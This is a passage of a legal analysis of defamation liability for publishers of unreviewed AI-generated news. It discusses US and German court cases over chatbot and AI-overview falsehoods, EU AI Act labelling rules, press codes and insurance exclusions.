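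The actual malice rule gives publishers a strange incentive not to review what they publish. An editor who seriously doubts a story and publishes it anyway may have acted with actual malice, while an owner who never reads it has no doubts about it. The Supreme Court held in 1968 that failing to investigate isn't reckless in itself, but in 1989 it limited this protection by distinguishing such a failure from deliberately avoiding the truth. A publisher that dropped its editors to save money probably wouldn't be found to have acted with actual malice on that ground alone, but one that dropped them to avoid learning about errors might be.

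It is less clear whether knowing the error rate makes the owner liable. Suppose the site publishes 50 stories a day and one in 100 contains a false accusation. An owner who has measured this knows that the site defames someone about every two days, but any one story has only a 1 percent chance of containing a false accusation. In the main American ruling so far, the court asked whether the company knew the statement was false or was "aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). A 1 percent chance seems too low to meet that test for a single story.

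Warnings create more legal risk for the publisher. The operator of Acutus, who published 42 stories that the site's AI reviewer had marked for revision, would have trouble claiming ignorance if one of those warnings concerned a false accusation. Even in a fully automated pipeline, where nobody sees the warning, a person decided what the software should do with it, and a claimant could argue that a rule to publish flagged accusations was reckless.

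### The cases so far

None of the cases in the table involves a conventional news publisher.

| Case | What produced the statement | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Chatbot | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Chatbot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Chatbot | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Search engine | Filed in March 2025; no judgment appears to have been reported |
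| Kiel regional court | Business-information site | Operator held liable in 2024 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Automated account on X | Preliminary order against xAI in September 2025 |
| Hamm appeal court | Chatbot on a company's website | Company held responsible in May 2026; not final |
| Munich regional court | Search engine | Preliminary order against Google in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

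Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit, saying Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist knew ChatGPT makes things up and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds: the journalist hadn't believed the statement, OpenAI wasn't at fault, and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

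Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. It also noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used.

Someone suing a news site could call an expert witness to describe the editing that American newspapers traditionally gave each story. The site could reply that many newspapers didn't always copy-edit what they posted online. A jury might reasonably expect a person to read an accusation against a named schoolteacher before publication, but not a football result.

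Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard and will therefore always meet it, while smaller competitors may not. Similarly, if most news sites stopped having people read routine stories, a site that did the same could more easily argue that its practice was normal.

The court also gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that its answers could be wrong. Walters had objected to this defence in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who spreads a rumour while admitting that it might not be true. A news site would probably get less protection from such a warning. The journalist in this case knew ChatGPT's weaknesses from experience, whereas people read news because they expect someone to have established the facts.

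OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped defeat the claim of actual malice. A publisher could likewise use its checking software as evidence of care, even if the software missed the false statement. But the software's records would help the claimant if they showed that the publisher routinely ignored its warnings.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, has a different argument because he had told Google about the problem. He lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. He had complained publicly about earlier statements since 2023, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.

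Google argued, among other things, that Starbuck hadn't described what the letters said. Adams let the case proceed. She noted that little case law addresses whose state of mind counts when an AI tool generates the statement, and she was not convinced that the people responsible for the tool's output were outside the legal department. But she only had to decide whether Starbuck could conceivably win if his allegations were true. At this stage she even declined to disregard the tool's own output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google was at fault.

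The case still suggests how a claimant might show that a publisher knew about an error even though no person reviewed the text. Once a complaint reaches someone with the power to act, that person knows about the alleged error. If the publisher then leaves the story up or lets the pipeline repeat it, it can no longer say that nobody knew. A site with no working contact address would receive fewer complaints, but a court might see the lack of an address as a deliberate attempt to avoid the truth.

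Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google, may be a better test of negligence. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers who cancelled contracts in late 2024 said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to people who apparently believed the false statement and acted on it. If the courts treat the company as a private figure, it won't have to prove actual malice.

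Future cases could involve companies with even fewer people to question. Less than two weeks before the Starbuck ruling, Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). A claimant could sue a news site with this structure, but might find no person there whose knowledge could prove actual malice.

### German courts and automated statements

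The Kiel ruling comes closest to the situation of an automated publisher. A website used its own software to answer searches about companies, and it published false information that damaged a business. The software had failed to recognise the error because its training hadn't prepared it for such cases. The court held the operator liable because it had deliberately used the software, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a report by the German parliament's research service. The operator therefore could not escape liability on the grounds that no employee had made the mistake.

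The court added that an operator can be liable for false information from other people if users get the impression that the operator has adopted it as its own. A site that rewrites press releases under its own name could easily fall within that rule.

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied similar reasoning to Google's AI overviews, the summaries shown with search results. Two related publishing companies complained that the overviews associated them with scams and dubious firms they had nothing to do with. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, and because none of the linked pages connected the companies to those firms.

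The court also thought Google could have checked the text, at least by comparing it with the pages it came from. Software can do much of this source checking. The judges considered whether the duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but the companies had already complained by email and through an online form.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the summary made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. It also pointed out that if Google weren't liable, the companies might have no one to take to court, since the linked websites had never made the false statements. The same problem would arise if a news pipeline combined two accurate articles into a false accusation and its operator weren't liable.

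Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the order, or detention for members of its management. A manager who never read the text could therefore have a strong personal interest in what the software publishes. But the ruling is not final, and Google told Connor, reporting for DW, that it would appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* notes that search engines have long used automated processes to organise and present information, so a higher court may set a different limit on liability. A news site would find it harder than a search engine to argue that it was only helping readers find other people's work.

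Two other German rulings support the same conclusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the Hamburg order barred xAI from spreading a false statement about an association through its Grok account on X. In the Hamm case, which concerned unfair competition, a chatbot on a company's website made false claims about medical specialist titles. The company denied responsibility for the chatbot's answers but lost, according to the law firm CMS. Another firm, MME (2026), thinks other areas of law may also hold whoever uses a chatbot responsible for its output. If so, a publisher couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the model.

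German law only partly solves the problem of text that no person has reviewed. A court doesn't need proof of fault to order a company to stop, but someone who wants damages usually has to prove carelessness. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages warn that carelessness will often be difficult to prove when AI is involved.

In England an honest mistake is no defence to libel, and publishing without human review could also deprive the publisher of the public-interest defence in the Defamation Act 2013. That defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. If nobody knew what was in the story, it is hard to see who held that belief.

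### When European publishers have to label AI text

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. Text that has been through "human review or editorial control" is exempt, as long as a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

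A named editor is therefore not enough for the exemption, but the wording doesn't make clear whether someone has to read each story. At Redazione Zero, Emilio Salmeri sets the rules and decides on corrections, which is editorial control in an ordinary sense. However, the exemption refers to a process that the content has undergone, which suggests that someone should have handled each text. On that stricter reading, Redazione Zero would have to label its articles. So would RuntimeWire if it published in the EU and Merket read stories only after they had appeared.

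Losing the exemption makes almost no difference to a site that already tells readers it is written by AI. It matters more to a publisher that wants to use AI without saying so, because that publisher has to pay someone to review the text. The exemption does not guarantee a careful review, since an editor who approves a story after ten seconds might still satisfy the wording.

*Haftungsrisiken und Urheberrecht beim Einsatz von KI* (Akin, Möllenkamp and Sirges, 2025), a student paper on German law, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50's transparency duties, the date in the original Act. Under the European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, publishers relying on the exemption would document who held editorial responsibility and how they reviewed the text. Such a record would at least make it possible to tell whether someone had read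 the text carefully or only clicked to approve it.

Labelling a story doesn't protect the publisher from a defamation claim. Akin and colleagues explain that breaches of the Act can lead to fines but don't directly create a right to compensation. But the Act's requirements can influence what a German court considers careful, so a publisher that claimed the exemption without doing the review might also weaken its position in a lawsuit.

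### State bills, press codes and insurance

A New York bill introduced in early 2026, the NY FAIR News Act, went further than the European rule. As introduced, it would have required news organisations to label stories written largely by AI and, even with the label, to have an employee with editorial authority review them before publication. Such a law would probably face a First Amendment challenge because it would regulate how newspapers edit.

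Press regulators tend to hold the publisher responsible. The German Press Council's code makes publishers responsible for all their editorial content, including anything generated by AI. In Britain, IPSO's code requires editors and publishers to ensure that staff and outside contributors follow it. It would be odd if a publisher could escape the code by replacing a contributor with a model. But these codes bind only publishers that have agreed to follow them, and an anonymous site like Acutus has little reason to do so.

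When a publisher is liable, its ability to pay often depends on its insurance. American general liability policies usually exclude libel claims against companies whose business is publishing, so a news site needs separate media liability cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Similar exclusions in media policies would be a much bigger problem for automated sites.

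A publisher should also check what it told its insurer. If the application said an editor reads every story or a lawyer reviews sensitive ones, and the publisher has since automated that work, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. For a small site, a refused claim could matter more than any dispute about actual malice.

### Is a responsible person enough?

Merket puts his name on every RuntimeWire story, including those he reads only after publication, and Salmeri takes responsibility for articles he never reviews. There is a reasonable case for this. The editor-in-chief of a large newspaper is answerable for the whole paper without reading every page, and German press laws have long required newspapers to name a responsible editor. Regardless of who read the draft, someone harmed by a story needs to know whom to contact and whether that person can correct it or pay damages.

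The responsible person can also do more good by changing the pipeline than by skimming its output. Salmeri's ban on crime reporting prevents a class of false accusations. An editor who spends a minute on each of 200 stories might miss several such accusations.

The comparison with a newspaper is flawed because a colleague has normally read any page that the editor-in-chief hasn't. That colleague might notice that an accusation looks wrong, phone the reporter or refuse to publish. In a fully automated pipeline, nobody has that chance before publication, even if someone accepts responsibility afterward.

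Legal responsibility also gives the publisher less reason to prevent errors because most people who are harmed never sue. Suppose a site publishes 10,000 stories a year, and 20 of them falsely accuse someone. If one in 50 of those people brings a claim and the average claim costs £50,000, the expected cost is £20,000 a year. Having someone read every story for five minutes at £30 an hour would cost £25,000. Even if this review caught every false accusation, skipping it would save the publisher £5,000 a year and leave 20 people defamed.

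These figures are invented, and a higher rate of claims would reverse the result. At one claim for every 25 false accusations, the expected cost would be £40,000 and the reader would be worth hiring. The publisher could also have the reader check only the stories that accuse someone. If those made up a tenth of the output, the checking would cost £2,500, far less than the expected cost of claims at either rate.

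Holding a publisher responsible for text that nobody has reviewed works best when the publisher is easy to find and can pay damages, and when a correction would repair most of the harm. A correction would repair most of the harm from a wrong kick-off time, but not from a report that lets neighbours identify the victim of a sexual offence.
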